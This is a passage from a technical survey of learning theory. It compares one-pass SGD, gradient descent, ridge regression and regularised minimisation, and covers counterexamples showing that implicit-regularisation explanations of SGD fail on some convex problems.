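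The irrelevant features cause the trouble because they let gradient descent fit each example with little effect on the others. Together they give each example a component of length about 1. The components of two different examples are nearly perpendicular, since their inner product is only about $1/\sqrt d$, which is at most $1/n$. Correcting an error of size $r_i$ on example $i$ takes a coefficient vector on the irrelevant features of length about $|r_i|$.

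If training runs to the end, gradient descent finds the shortest coefficient vector that fits every example. Its first coefficient $\beta_1$ must then minimise, approximately,

$$\beta_1^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_{i1}\beta_1)^2,$$

where $x_{i1}$ is the first feature of example $i$. This is ridge regression on the first feature alone with $\lambda = 1/n$, although nobody added a penalty. The fraction of the true coefficient that it leaves out is

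$$\frac{1/n}{n^{-0.9} + 1/n} = \frac{1}{1+n^{0.1}} ,$$

and squaring this gives an excess risk of order $n^{-0.2}$.

Stopping earlier does not help. Without noise, the training errors stay nearly proportional to the first feature throughout the run, and each gradient step splits the correction between the first coefficient and the private labels in the same ratio, so the labels always account for a share $1/(1+n^{0.1})$ of the fit. When the training errors reach zero, the gradient is also zero, and the first coefficient stops growing before it reaches its true value. With 10,000 examples it is 28% too small, which gives an excess risk of about 0.08. An explicit ridge penalty would shrink the coefficient further. Only a negative penalty, of about $-1/n$, could cancel the built-in penalty.

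In SGD, the private labels from past examples barely reduce the error on a fresh example, so the first coefficient keeps receiving the full correction. After $n$ steps of constant size $\epsilon$, the missing fraction of that coefficient is about $e^{-\epsilon n^{0.1}}$, which eventually falls faster than any power of $1/n$. SGD does put weight on the irrelevant features, but there are so many of them that this adds only about $\epsilon^2 n/d \le \epsilon^2/n$ to the risk, up to a constant. With 10,000 examples and a step size of 1, SGD misses 8% of the coefficient, and its excess risk is about 0.007.

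The SGD in the theorem is much slower. It starts with a step size of about 1/4 and keeps halving it, so the bound on the remaining bias is $e^{-n^{0.1}/(2\ln n)}$, which drops below $1/n$ only when $n$ is around $10^{43}$. With 10,000 examples, it would leave about three quarters of the signal's variance unexplained and do far worse than gradient descent. The published separation is therefore asymptotic, though the mechanism also matters at ordinary sample sizes if the steps are large enough.

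The next table gives the excess risks as powers of $n$, ignoring logarithms. The power-law rows show guaranteed rates for the worst problem in each class.

| Problem | Ridge, best penalty | One-pass SGD | Gradient descent, best stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $a=2$, $r=1/8$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
| Power law, $a=2$, $r=1/2$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
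| Power law, $a=2$, $r=2$ | $n^{-4/5}$ | $n^{-8/9}$ | $n^{-8/9}$ |
| Hard example for gradient descent | $n^{-1/5}$ | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1/5}$ |

The result in the last row also holds for noiseless outcomes, where unpenalised least squares would have no error if there were fewer features than examples. Wu and colleagues believe this is the first proof that SGD can beat least squares on noiseless data.

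### When gradient descent is never much worse

The hard example needs a long tail of small eigenvalues whose sum is large. Wu and colleagues rule out such tails with a condition on the spectrum. For some constant $C$ and every cutoff $\mu$ between zero and the largest eigenvalue,

$$\frac1\mu\sum_{\mu_i<\mu}\mu_i \;\le\; C\cdot\#\{i : \mu_i > \mu\}.$$

The variance below the cutoff, divided by the cutoff, must be at most a constant $C$ times the number of eigenvalues above it. This condition limits the built-in penalty from the weak directions. If the cutoff is $\mu = 1/t$ and $k$ eigenvalues exceed it, the penalty is at most $C(k/n)$ times $1/t$. When $k$ is below $n$, the penalty is therefore at most $C$ times the regularisation from early stopping.

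Eigenvalues that fall exponentially or as $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$ satisfy the condition. Eigenvalues of $1/(i\ln^a i)$ fall slightly too slowly to satisfy it. The hard example violates it badly, because at the cutoff $1/n$ the left side is about $n$ and only one eigenvalue lies above the cutoff. Heavy-tailed spectra like this are also the ones that allow benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well.

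If the condition holds and the signal variance is at most a constant times the noise variance, then for every step size up to $1/(4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma))$, gradient descent has a stopping time at which its excess risk is at most a constant times that of SGD. The theorem places no further restriction on the true coefficients. The probability that the bound fails shrinks exponentially with the number of strong directions, so the guarantee is weak when there are few of them.

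The power-law class only requires eigenvalues to fall at least as fast as $i^{-a}$, so it includes spectra with a single large eigenvalue followed by a flat tail. For $1 < a < 1.4$, Wu and colleagues adapt the hard example to fit inside the class. With $a = 1.1$, SGD has an excess risk of about $1/n$, while gradient descent has one of at least order $n^{-1/2}$. Gradient descent is still minimax optimal over the class, because minimax optimality depends only on the worst problem in it.

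Shuffling the data and running SGD for several epochs might combine the benefits of both methods. Wu and colleagues note that this procedure is one-pass SGD if it stops after the first epoch, and that it approaches gradient flow as the step size goes to zero. With good tuning it should therefore never do worse than either. They leave open whether it can also beat the better of the two by a power of $n$ on some problems. Drawing examples with replacement for many passes would not work, because the noise can only add risk to the gradient descent path.

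For the same reason, one-pass SGD is not a noisy copy of the ridge path. In the hard example, it outperforms every point on the ridge and gradient descent paths by a factor that grows as a power of $n$. Noise around either path could not produce this improvement on average.

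## SGD learns where no regulariser explains why

The results for one-pass SGD so far come from linear regression, where its average path and the ridge path both have formulas. An older guarantee for SGD does not require a linear model and holds for almost any convex loss. This guarantee is a hard test for the idea that SGD works because it implicitly regularises, since that explanation would have to cover all these losses at once.

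### Learning from arbitrary convex losses

In stochastic convex optimisation, an unknown distribution generates examples $z$, and each example defines a loss $f(w;z)$ for every parameter vector $w$ in a ball. The losses must be convex and Lipschitz but are otherwise unrestricted, so they need not involve features, labels or a linear score. The aim is to bring the population loss $F(w)$ close to its minimum. Let the ball have radius 1 and every loss be 1-Lipschitz, so that no gradient is longer than 1.

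One pass of SGD achieves this in any number of dimensions. Let $w^*$ be the best point in the ball, $g_t$ the gradient on example $t$ and $\eta$ the step size. One step changes the squared distance to $w^*$ as follows:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2 .$$

(If a step leaves the ball, SGD moves back to the nearest point inside it, which only reduces the distance.) In one pass, $g_t$ is on average the gradient of $F$ at $w_t$, and convexity makes the average of $g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$ at least $F(w_t)-F(w^*)$. Adding up $n$ steps from a zero start gives

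$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}\,F(w_t) - F(w^*) \le \frac{1}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

With $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$, the right side is $1/\sqrt n$. By convexity, the average of the iterates has at most this excess risk, regardless of the number of parameters.

Minimising the training loss has no such guarantee. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gives an example where the loss is the length of $w$ after deleting a random half of its coordinates. The population loss is smallest at $w = 0$. But with $n$ examples and $2^n$ coordinates, there is a 63% chance that at least one coordinate is deleted in every example. The unit vector along that coordinate then has a training loss of 0 and a population loss of 1/2.

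Exponentially many coordinates may seem like cheating, but Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, needs only about six per example. He starts with $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above 1/2. Each example draws a random subset $V$ of them, including each with probability one half, and has the loss

$$\max\left\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\, v\cdot w\right\}.$$

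With at most $d/6$ examples, it is more likely than not that some vector appears in none of the subsets. That vector has the lowest possible training loss, 1/2, but its population loss is 3/4.

Feldman's problem also has a good minimiser of the training loss, at zero, so a lucky choice of minimiser could still succeed. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) rules this out with a problem in $6n$ dimensions whose minimiser is unique. With probability at least one half, every point whose training loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess risk above a constant. Each example pulls one block of coordinates in its own direction, so at the minimum this block encodes which examples are in the sample. A convex coupling term moves a second block towards a direction that no example in the sample penalises but at least half of all possible examples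 do.

Adding the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ solves the problem. Swapping one of the $n$ examples changes the slope of the objective by at most $2/n$, and the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least $\lambda$, so the minimiser moves by at most $2/(\lambda n)$. Because the solution depends so little on any single example, its loss on new data exceeds its training loss by at most $2/(\lambda n)$ on average. The penalty adds at most $\lambda/2$ to the excess risk. With $\lambda = 2/\sqrt n$, the excess risk is at most $2/\sqrt n$, twice the bound for SGD.

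The kind of penalty matters, since Feldman shows that an l1 penalty, as in the lasso, does not help in the worst case. He shifts the losses to a region where all coordinates are positive, so that the penalty is linear there, and subtracts that linear function from every loss to cancel the penalty.

SGD and l2-regularised minimisation therefore learn every problem of this kind at the same rate, while plain minimisation can fail. The obvious guess is that SGD implicitly performs l2-regularised minimisation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss how to read the online gradient method behind the SGD guarantee as minimising an implicit regularised problem.

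### A regulariser chosen in advance

Dauber and colleagues tested that guess for every regulariser, not just the l2 penalty. A regulariser here is any function $r(w)$ that assigns a penalty to each point, apart from some degenerate cases. If SGD is implicitly biased towards low values of $r$, no point with a training loss as low as that of SGD's output should have a clearly lower penalty.

Suppose first that $r$ must be the same for all problems and is strongly convex with curvature at least $\lambda$. The proof uses two loss functions that are both zero on the short segment from $(0,1)$ to $(0.024, 1)$ and positive elsewhere. One is a multiple of the squared distance to the segment, so descent from the origin goes straight up to $(0,1)$. The other uses the skewed distance from the half-line problem, which makes descent drift to the right as it rises. This drift would carry it well past 0.024,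 so it ends at $(0.024, 1)$.

A strongly convex $r$ has a single lowest point on the segment, which is at least 0.012 away from one of the two ends. Knowing $r$, we can pick the loss that sends SGD to that end. The lowest point of $r$ on the segment then has a training loss as low as the point SGD converges to, and its penalty is lower by at least $0.00007\lambda$. The same problem rules out the l2 penalty as an explanation, but other choices of $r$ may need the other loss.

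The argument extends to regularisers that are not convex. Dauber and colleagues show that any admissible $r$ gives different penalties to some pair of points $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $w_2$ is $w_1$ plus a tiny sideways step. This holds even for a penalty that depends only on length, because the sideways step makes the vector slightly longer. Gradient descent behaves the same way when the coordinates are rotated, so one can rotate the two loss functions and move the edge of the segment until its ends are $w_1$ and $w_2$. On one of the losses, SGD then goes to the point with the higher penalty.

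These results concern how to describe SGD, not how well it performs. In these problems, every example has the same loss function, so SGD is identical to gradient descent, and every point on the segment is perfect on new data. The gap between SGD's penalty and the lowest penalty depends on $r$ and can be tiny. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-size and Multiple-epochs*, object that for the squared length this gap is only as large as the penalty strength, which normally shrinks as the sample grows. SGD might therefore still be an approximate l2-regularised minimiser.

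### A regulariser fitted to the problem

In a more flexible theory, the regulariser can depend on the distribution of the examples but not on the particular sample. A learning problem with a single loss function cannot refute this theory, because SGD always ends at the same point there, and the distance from that point is a regulariser that fits perfectly. A counterexample needs a distribution for which SGD ends at different points on different samples.

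Dauber and colleagues get this behaviour from two functions in the plane. With signs chosen for convenience, they are

$$f(w;\pm1) = \max\left\{0,\ c\,\|v_{\pm1}\|^2 - v_{\pm1}\cdot w\right\}, \qquad v_{1} = \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac34\right),\quad v_{-1} = \left(0,\tfrac34\right),$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant. Each function slopes down from the origin for a very short distance and is flat from there on. One SGD step on $f(w;1)$ leads to $\eta v_1$, and one step on $f(w;-1)$ leads to $\eta v_{-1}$. Both points lie on the flat part of both functions, so SGD never moves again. The coin toss that picked the function has determined where SGD ends up, and the two possible end points are $\eta/4$ apart with the same loss of zero.

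One such plane gives only a small difference, so the full problem has $5n$ planes, or $10n$ dimensions. To draw each example, we pick a plane at random and toss a fair coin to choose one of the two functions on it. After $n$ examples, about 82% of them are the only example in their plane. Reversing the coin tosses for all of those examples gives a second sample that is exactly as likely as the first. With steps of $1/\sqrt n$, the final iterates for the two samples each have length about 0.73 and are about 0.23 apart, however large $n$ is. Both iterates have zero loss on both samples.

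The two samples are equally likely, so for any regulariser $r$, the other end point has a penalty no higher than that of SGD's output at least half of the time. When it does and $r$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex, the midpoint of the two end points has a penalty lower than SGD's by at least $\lambda/8$ times their squared distance, or about $0.006\lambda$, and its training loss is also zero. The formal theorem covers the average of the iterates and steps up to $C/\sqrt n$ for a constant $C > 2$, and gives a gap of at least $0.01\,\lambda n\eta^2/C$ with probability at least 0.1. The same distribution works for every strongly convex regulariser, including those built with full knowledge of it. The gap shrinks if the steps are much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, but then SGD also loses its guarantee.

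Regularisers that are not strongly convex need a different test, because many points can tie for the lowest penalty. Some bias of this weak sort always exists. For example, restricting $w$ to the unit ball is a regulariser, and SGD respects it. What matters is whether the regulariser narrows down the solutions enough to explain why SGD does well on new data. Dauber and colleagues therefore define the set of competing solutions,

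$$K = \{w : F_S(w) \le F_S(w_S)\ \text{ and }\ r(w)\le r(w_S)\},$$

where $F_S$ is the training loss and $w_S$ is SGD's output. If $r$ explains generalisation, an arbitrary member of $K$ should be a safe choice.

They call a set statistically complex for $m$ examples if minimising over it can overfit on some problem. This means that for some distribution over 1-Lipschitz convex losses, with probability at least 1/10 over the $m$ examples, some point in the set has zero training loss but a population loss above a fixed $\epsilon_0$. Feldman's construction shows that the unit ball in $6m$ dimensions is complex in this sense. Their main theorem gives a distribution for which, whatever the regulariser, $K$ is statistically complex for $2n$ examples with probability at least 1/10. For steps of $1/\sqrt n$, the theorem's $\epsilon_0$ is below 0.00001, but it does not shrink as $n$ grows.

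The proof compares SGD's end point with those obtained by reversing any of the coin tosses. If $m$ examples are alone in their planes, there are $2^m$ possible end points, which are arranged like the corners of an $m$-dimensional cube and all have the same training loss. With probability at least $1/2$, at least half of the corners have a penalty no higher than SGD's, so they belong to $K$. Feldman's construction shows that the corners of such a cube are statistically complex for $m/6$ examples, and the same is true of any half of them. Since $m/6$ is less than $n$, each example in the final version covers 124 planes instead of one, which makes the cube large enough. The dimension is then $100{,}000\,n$.

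This is weaker than a proof that SGD has no useful bias. The definition lets the overfitting happen on a different distribution from the one that SGD trained on. In the one-plane version of the problem, every point in the unit ball has population loss at most about $0.35/\sqrt n$, because each example depends on only one of $5n$ planes and a vector of length 1 cannot have a large component in many of them. The restriction to the ball therefore fully explains generalisation there. The theorem rules out only explanations that would hold for every convex problem regardless of its losses, and Dauber and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable regulariser could account for generalisation on a specific problem.

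The theorem also needs at least as many dimensions as examples, up to a constant. Once $n$ is well above $d/\epsilon^2$, the training loss is within $\epsilon$ of the population loss everywhere in the ball, so no subset of the ball can be statistically complex. The paper leaves open whether a distribution-dependent, strongly convex regulariser could describe SGD in low dimensions.

They have a partial answer in two dimensions, for losses that are convex only on average. Each example has loss $w_1$, $-w_1$, $w_2$ or $-w_2$ with equal probability, except that the losses $\pm w_1$ are zero outside the square where both coordinates are at most 1/4 in size. SGD then takes a random walk, and its first coordinate freezes when the walk leaves the square. Above or below the square, the training loss does not depend on $w_1$, so SGD's output has the same training loss as its mirror image, with the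 sign of $w_1$ flipped, and as the point halfway between them. With a probability that does not shrink with $n$, a strictly convex regulariser gives at least one of these two other points a lower penalty than SGD's output. The population loss in this problem is zero everywhere, so there is nothing to learn.

### When regularised minimisation fails altogether

When every loss is convex, l2-regularised minimisation still matches SGD's rate, even though the two methods may choose different points. Kale and colleagues look for problems where regularised minimisation cannot match SGD. They require only the population loss to be convex, not the loss on each example. The proof of SGD's guarantee needs only this weaker condition, so SGD still achieves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, up to constants, if the gradients have bounded variance, but the stability argument for the l2 penalty no longer holds.

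Their theorem states that for any regulariser there is a problem on which SGD learns at this rate but the minimiser of training loss plus regulariser has an excess risk above a constant. The losses are

$$f(w;x,y) = y\,\|(w-a)\odot x\|,$$

where $x$ is a random vector of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, $y$ is $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ with probability 0.4, and $a$ is a unit vector along one coordinate. On average the positive signs win, so the population loss is 0.2 times the average length of $(w-a)\odot x$. It is convex and has its minimum at $a$.

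With more than about $2^n$ coordinates, there is very likely a spurious one that is 0 in every example with $y=+1$ and 1 in every example with $y=-1$. Increasing $w$ along this coordinate only lowers the training loss. The unit vector along it has a training loss of about $-0.18$, compared with 0 for $a$, but its population loss is about 0.17. The l2 penalty is the same for both unit vectors, so it cannot favour $a$. A penalty strong enough to suppress the spurious coordinate also pulls $w$ towards zero, where the excess risk is 0.1.

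For an arbitrary regulariser, Kale and colleagues find the lowest penalty near each coordinate's unit vector and place $a$ on the coordinate where this value is highest. Some point near the spurious unit vector then has a penalty no higher than that of any point near $a$ and a clearly lower training loss, so the regularised minimiser cannot lie near $a$. Tuning the regulariser's strength on the sample does not help, because scaling both penalties does not change which is lower. The constant in the proof is small, 1/20,000, but SGD's excess risk goes to zero.

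Kale and colleagues note that one can adapt Feldman's construction to get the same result with a number of dimensions proportional to $n$, so the exponential dimension is not essential. However, the theorem does require the regulariser to be fixed before the problem is chosen. If the regulariser could depend on the distribution, a multiple of the distance from $a$ would solve the problem. So this theorem does not replace the cube construction, which defeats distribution-dependent regularisers, but only in the weaker sense of leaving too many competing solutions.

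Kale and colleagues also give a problem on which full-batch gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order $n^{-5/12}$ for every step size and stopping time, while SGD achieves $n^{-1/2}$. That makes gradient descent about twice as bad with 10,000 examples and three times as bad with a million, ignoring constants. They start from a known problem on which $T$ steps of size $\eta$ leave an excess risk of order

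$$\eta\sqrt T + \frac{1}{\eta T}.$$

This alone would allow a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ with $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$. An extra coordinate, whose loss has random kinks spaced $n^{-5/4}$ apart, rules out such small steps. The kinks cancel in the population loss, but about half of them leave flat spots in the training loss, and a run with steps smaller than the spacing will very probably get stuck on one. With the smallest remaining step size, $n^{-5/4}$, the best rate is $n^{-5/12}$, reached at $T = n^{5/3}$ steps. The kinks make the loss on individual examples non-convex, so the argument does not apply when every example's loss is convex.

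Fresh data do not always fully explain SGD's advantage either. In another of their problems, $k$ passes over the data reach an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt{nk}$, while a single pass cannot do better than order $1/\sqrt n$ and the excess risk of regularised minimisation stays above a positive constant. Each example contains $k$ independent pieces, and a control coordinate that grows during training determines which piece the loss depends on. The gradients in each pass therefore depend on data that SGD has not used before.

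### Worst cases and structured problems

All these problems were designed to make a particular explanation fail. A person fitting a regression has no reason to expect random masks or an adversary who puts the answer where the regulariser is highest. Burla and Livni raise this objection to their own theorem, which shows that bad problems exist, not that they are common. They reply that SGD and l2-regularised minimisation succeed on every convex problem with a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension. An explanation of that success must therefore cover the worst cases too, and they conclude that implicit bias, like several other proposed explanations, does not.

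The reply is convincing about the general guarantee, but it does not apply to an explanation of SGD's success on one family of problems. In linear prediction with bounded features, for example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the gap between training and population loss among vectors of bounded length shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions. A bias towards short vectors is then enough to explain generalisation, though it is not enough for arbitrary convex losses. The bound does not cover the counterexamples because their losses, such as a masked length or a maximum over thousands of directions, depend on many numbers at once rather than on a single score.

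In least squares, the l2 account also describes the average path of SGD with replacement well, though it does not determine the risk. Researchers studying linear models have moved on to which bias is best. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) studies this question for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. The user chooses a convex function that determines the bias, and the paper examines which function gives the lowest error on new data.

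Most of the theorems above fix the regulariser before the data arrive, so they leave open an explanation based on regularisers that depend on the sample. If any such regulariser is allowed, though, the explanation is empty. Kale and colleagues point out that every algorithm minimises a regulariser that is lowest at its own output. The penalties that Rudoler and colleagues recover from trained weights have a similar problem when they are fitted to a single model.

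A specific formula is a more serious proposal. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) builds on the modified loss of Smith and colleagues and argues that SGD with replacement and batches of size $B$ implicitly penalises

$$\frac{1}{B}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f(w;z_i) - \nabla F_S(w)\|^2,$$

the variance of the gradients across training examples divided by the batch size. It argues that this reduces the variability of the algorithm's output and so narrows the gap between training and population loss. Because the penalty uses the training examples, the impossibility theorems do not cover it directly. But it would not single out a solution in the cube problem of Dauber and colleagues, because every training gradient is zero at every corner of the cube and so the penalty is zero at all of them.

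## Full-batch gradient descent can overfit where SGD does not

One pass of SGD and l2-regularised minimisation both learn every convex Lipschitz problem at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, while plain minimisation of the training loss can fail completely. Full-batch gradient descent approaches a minimiser of the training loss, but stopping early might prevent overfitting, as it does in least squares.

In the general convex setting the protection turns out to be expensive. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, fix any step size $\eta$, number of steps $T$ and sample size $n$. They then construct a problem, in a high enough dimension, on which the average iterate of gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order

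$$\min\left\{\eta\sqrt T + \frac{1}{\eta T},\ 1\right\}.$$

The term $1/(\eta T)$ is the training error that remains when descent stops too soon. The term $\eta\sqrt T$ is overfitting. An earlier upper bound, by Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, has the same two terms and one more. On every convex Lipschitz problem the excess risk is at most of order

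$$\eta\sqrt T + \frac{1}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta T}{n}.$$

The usual step size is $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$, which brings the training loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of its minimum. Then $\eta\sqrt T = 1$, so the excess risk can stay above a constant however many steps are run. The lower bound is smallest at $\eta = T^{-3/4}$, where it is of order $T^{-1/4}$, so gradient descent needs about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps to reach an excess risk of $\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for SGD. For an excess risk of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps for gradient descent and 100 for SGD. Each gradient descent step also uses all 100 examples, so gradient descent computes a million gradients in total and SGD computes 100.

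The bad problem depends on $\eta$ and $T$, so the theorem shows that each setting fails on some problem but does not give a single problem on which every setting fails.

### How descent finds the bad solution

The construction combines two functions that do little harm on their own. One is $\max\{0, w_1, \dots, w_d\}$, which has slope 1 wherever the largest coordinate is even slightly positive. If every coordinate starts at one millionth and the step size is 0.05, descent lowers the first coordinate to about $-0.05$, then the second, which is now the largest, and so on. After 100 steps, 100 coordinates are at $-0.05$ and $w$ has length 0.5, although the function was within a millionth of its minimum all along. If the coordinates had started at minus one millionth, $w$ would not have moved. Bassily and colleagues used this function to show that swapping one example can move the output by order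 $\eta\sqrt T$. In their example this does not affect prediction, because all the minimisers do equally well on new data.

The other function penalizes the displacement, but only on new data. It is the masked length of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in which each example deletes a random half of the coordinates. If the dimension is well above $T\cdot 2^n$, there are more than $T$ unseen coordinates, which every training example deletes, and moving along them does not increase the masked length on the training set.

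Adding the two functions together is not enough, because descent would lower all the coordinates in turn and the masked length would push back to zero any that some training example keeps. Amir and colleagues therefore add a linear term, multiplied by a tiny constant. For each example, its slope is $-1/(2n)$ along the coordinates that the example deletes and $+1$ along those it keeps. Averaged over the sample, the slope is $-1/(2n)$ for an unseen coordinate and at least $+1/(2n)$ for any other. The first step of descent lifts the unseen coordinates just above zero and pushes all the others just below. A small adjustment makes the masked length ignore these tiny dips. From then on, the maximum function acts on the unseen coordinates one at a time and lowers each by a full step.

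With 100 steps of size 0.05, the training loss stays practically at zero. A new example keeps about half of the 100 lowered coordinates, so its loss is about $0.05\sqrt{50} = 0.35$ at the last iterate and 0.2 at the average iterate. Both losses were practically zero at the starting point, $w = 0$, so training only made the model worse.

SGD avoids this overfitting because its first gradient depends on only one example, which doesn't reveal which coordinates the later examples will delete, whereas the first full-batch gradient depends on the entire sample.

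### Adding an l2 penalty

The exact l2-regularised solution has a good guarantee on new data, so it seems natural to run gradient descent on the regularised objective instead. Amir and colleagues do this with step sizes $2/(\lambda(t+1))$, a standard choice that brings the regularised objective within order $1/(\lambda T)$ of its minimum after $T$ steps. They show that the excess risk can still be at least of order

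$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt T} + \lambda,\ 1\right\}.$$

The best $\lambda$ is $T^{-1/4}$, and the number of steps for an error of $\epsilon$ is again $1/\epsilon^4$.

With these step sizes, the last iterate is $-1/\lambda$ times a weighted average of all past gradients. In the construction above, nearly every gradient points along a different unseen coordinate, so these gradients are perpendicular to one another and the iterate has length about $1.15/(\lambda\sqrt T)$. This ignores projections onto the unit ball, which matter only early in the run. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the length is 0.37 and the loss on new data is about 0.26. The exact regularised solution is practically the zero vector and has almost no loss. Yet the regularised objective at the last iterate is only 0.007 above its minimum.

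How can such a small gap allow such a large error? Let $\Delta$ be the gap. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least $\lambda$, so the iterate is within $\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$ of the regularised solution. In the example this limit is 0.37, which is the actual distance. The Lipschitz transfer argument then allows the risks to differ by as much as the distance, up to a constant. Amir and colleagues show that for gradient descent this allowance is not just slack in the proof, since the excess risk can be at least of order

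$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\Delta/\lambda} + \lambda,\ 1\right\}.$$

For a test error of $\epsilon$, we need $\lambda$ to be at most about $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ to be at most about $\lambda\epsilon^2$, and so at most about $\epsilon^3$. The regularised objective must therefore be minimised to within about a thousandth for an error of 0.1, and a millionth for an error of 0.01. (Amir and colleagues give the requirement as $\epsilon^2$, which leaves out the factor $\lambda$.) A model can therefore come very close to minimising the regularised objective and still not have the regularised solution's guarantee.

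The lower bound covers one step-size schedule, and Amir and colleagues left open whether another method could do better. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (2021) largely answers that question. It shows that any method using only exact gradients of the training loss, including accelerated and regularised variants, needs at least order $1/\epsilon^4$ steps or a sample size that grows with the dimension.

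### Infinitely small steps

The overfitting in the construction comes from overshooting. Each unseen coordinate is a hair above zero and needs to fall by a hair, but a step lowers it by $\eta$. Fix the elapsed time $t = \eta T$ and shrink the steps. There are now $t/\eta$ overshoots of size $\eta$, in perpendicular directions, so their combined length is

$$\eta\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{\eta t},$$

which goes to zero with $\eta$. Gradient flow has no overshoots and stays near the origin in this problem.

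It does well on every other convex Lipschitz problem too, and the proof is short. Run gradient flow on two data sets that differ in one example, and call the two paths $x$ and $y$. If both followed the same training loss, convexity would prevent them from moving apart. The two losses differ in one example out of $n$, so their gradients at any point differ by at most $2/n$, and the distance between the paths grows at a rate of at most $2/n$. After time $t$ it is at most $2t/n$. As with the l2 penalty, this stability means that the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most $2t/n$ on average. The training loss itself is within $1/(2t)$ of that of any vector in the unit ball, by the same travel argument that works for smooth losses. Together,

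$$\text{excess risk} \le \frac{1}{2t} + \frac{2t}{n}.$$

At $t = \sqrt n/2$ this is $2/\sqrt n$, the same rate as SGD, in any dimension.

The bound for the exact l2-regularised solution is $\frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{2}{\lambda n}$, which equals the gradient flow bound at $\lambda = 1/t$. The two proofs treat the methods separately and neither uses the distance between them, so this match does not show that gradient flow learns because it imitates ridge regression. Both methods depend little on any single example. In the half-line problem of Dauber and colleagues, they converge to different points, and the bounds hold for both.

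Finite steps add one thing to the argument. When both runs take a step, the squared distance between them also increases by the squared difference of the steps, which can be as much as $4\eta^2$. Over $T$ steps this accumulates to $4\eta^2T$. Bassily and colleagues solve the resulting recurrence and find that the distance is at most

$$2\eta\sqrt T + \frac{4\eta T}{n}.$$

To match gradient flow up to constants, $\eta\sqrt T$ must be of order $1/\sqrt n$ and $\eta T$ of order $\sqrt n$, so $T$ must be of order $n^2$. The table shows how much computation this takes for 10,000 examples and 1-Lipschitz losses.

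| Method | Step size | Steps | Single-example gradients | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one pass | 0.01 | $10^4$ | $10^4$ | at most 0.01 |
| Gradient descent, usual step size | 0.01 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ | of order 1 on some problems |
| Gradient descent, tiny steps | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10^8$ | $10^{12}$ | at most 0.04 |
| Gradient flow to $t = 50$ | limit of zero | no limit | no limit | at most 0.02 |

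The continuous-time limit gives the right statistical rate here, but it describes an algorithm that needs a hundred million times as much computation as SGD, which makes it impractical for training.

The problem comes entirely from kinks in the loss. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) showed that when the loss is smooth and the steps are small compared with the inverse of its curvature, a gradient step on a convex function never moves two points farther apart. The bound for SGD is then $\frac{2}{n}$ times the sum of the step sizes, with no $\eta\sqrt T$ term. The same reasoning covers full-batch descent. If the curvature is at most 1, then 50 steps of size 1 on 10,000 examples have the same bound as gradient flow to time 50, which is 0.02.

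### Training for too long

The remaining term in the upper bound, $\eta T/n$, depends only on elapsed time, so smaller steps do not reduce it. Amir and colleagues showed that gradient flow overfits if it runs for too long, but only for $\eta T$ above roughly $2^{2n}$, which left open whether early stopping matters at any realistic time.

Burla and Livni closed most of that gap in 2026. For $\eta T$ above $\sqrt n$, they construct a problem in $6n$ dimensions on which gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order

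$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{3/2}}},\ 1\right\}.$$

When $\eta T$ is at least about $n^{3/2}$, this bound follows from the result about near-minimisers. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent brings the training loss within order $1/(\eta T)$ of its minimum, and for runs this long that is close enough for the result to apply. For shorter runs, the bound comes from analysing the iterates directly.

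With 10,000 examples, the best stopping time is around 50. At a time of 10,000, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1. By a time of a million, the lower bound is also of order 1. The true rate in between is still open, as is the case of smooth losses, which the construction does not cover.

Training to the exact minimum is safe on the regularised objective, where the error comes from stopping too early, but it can overfit badly on the plain training loss.

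### How many dimensions it takes

Later work found that gradient descent needs more examples than the original construction shows. That construction needs at least $T\cdot2^{n+5}$ dimensions, which is impractically many. It shows only that the number of examples must grow with the logarithm of the dimension, which alone would be a mild restriction.

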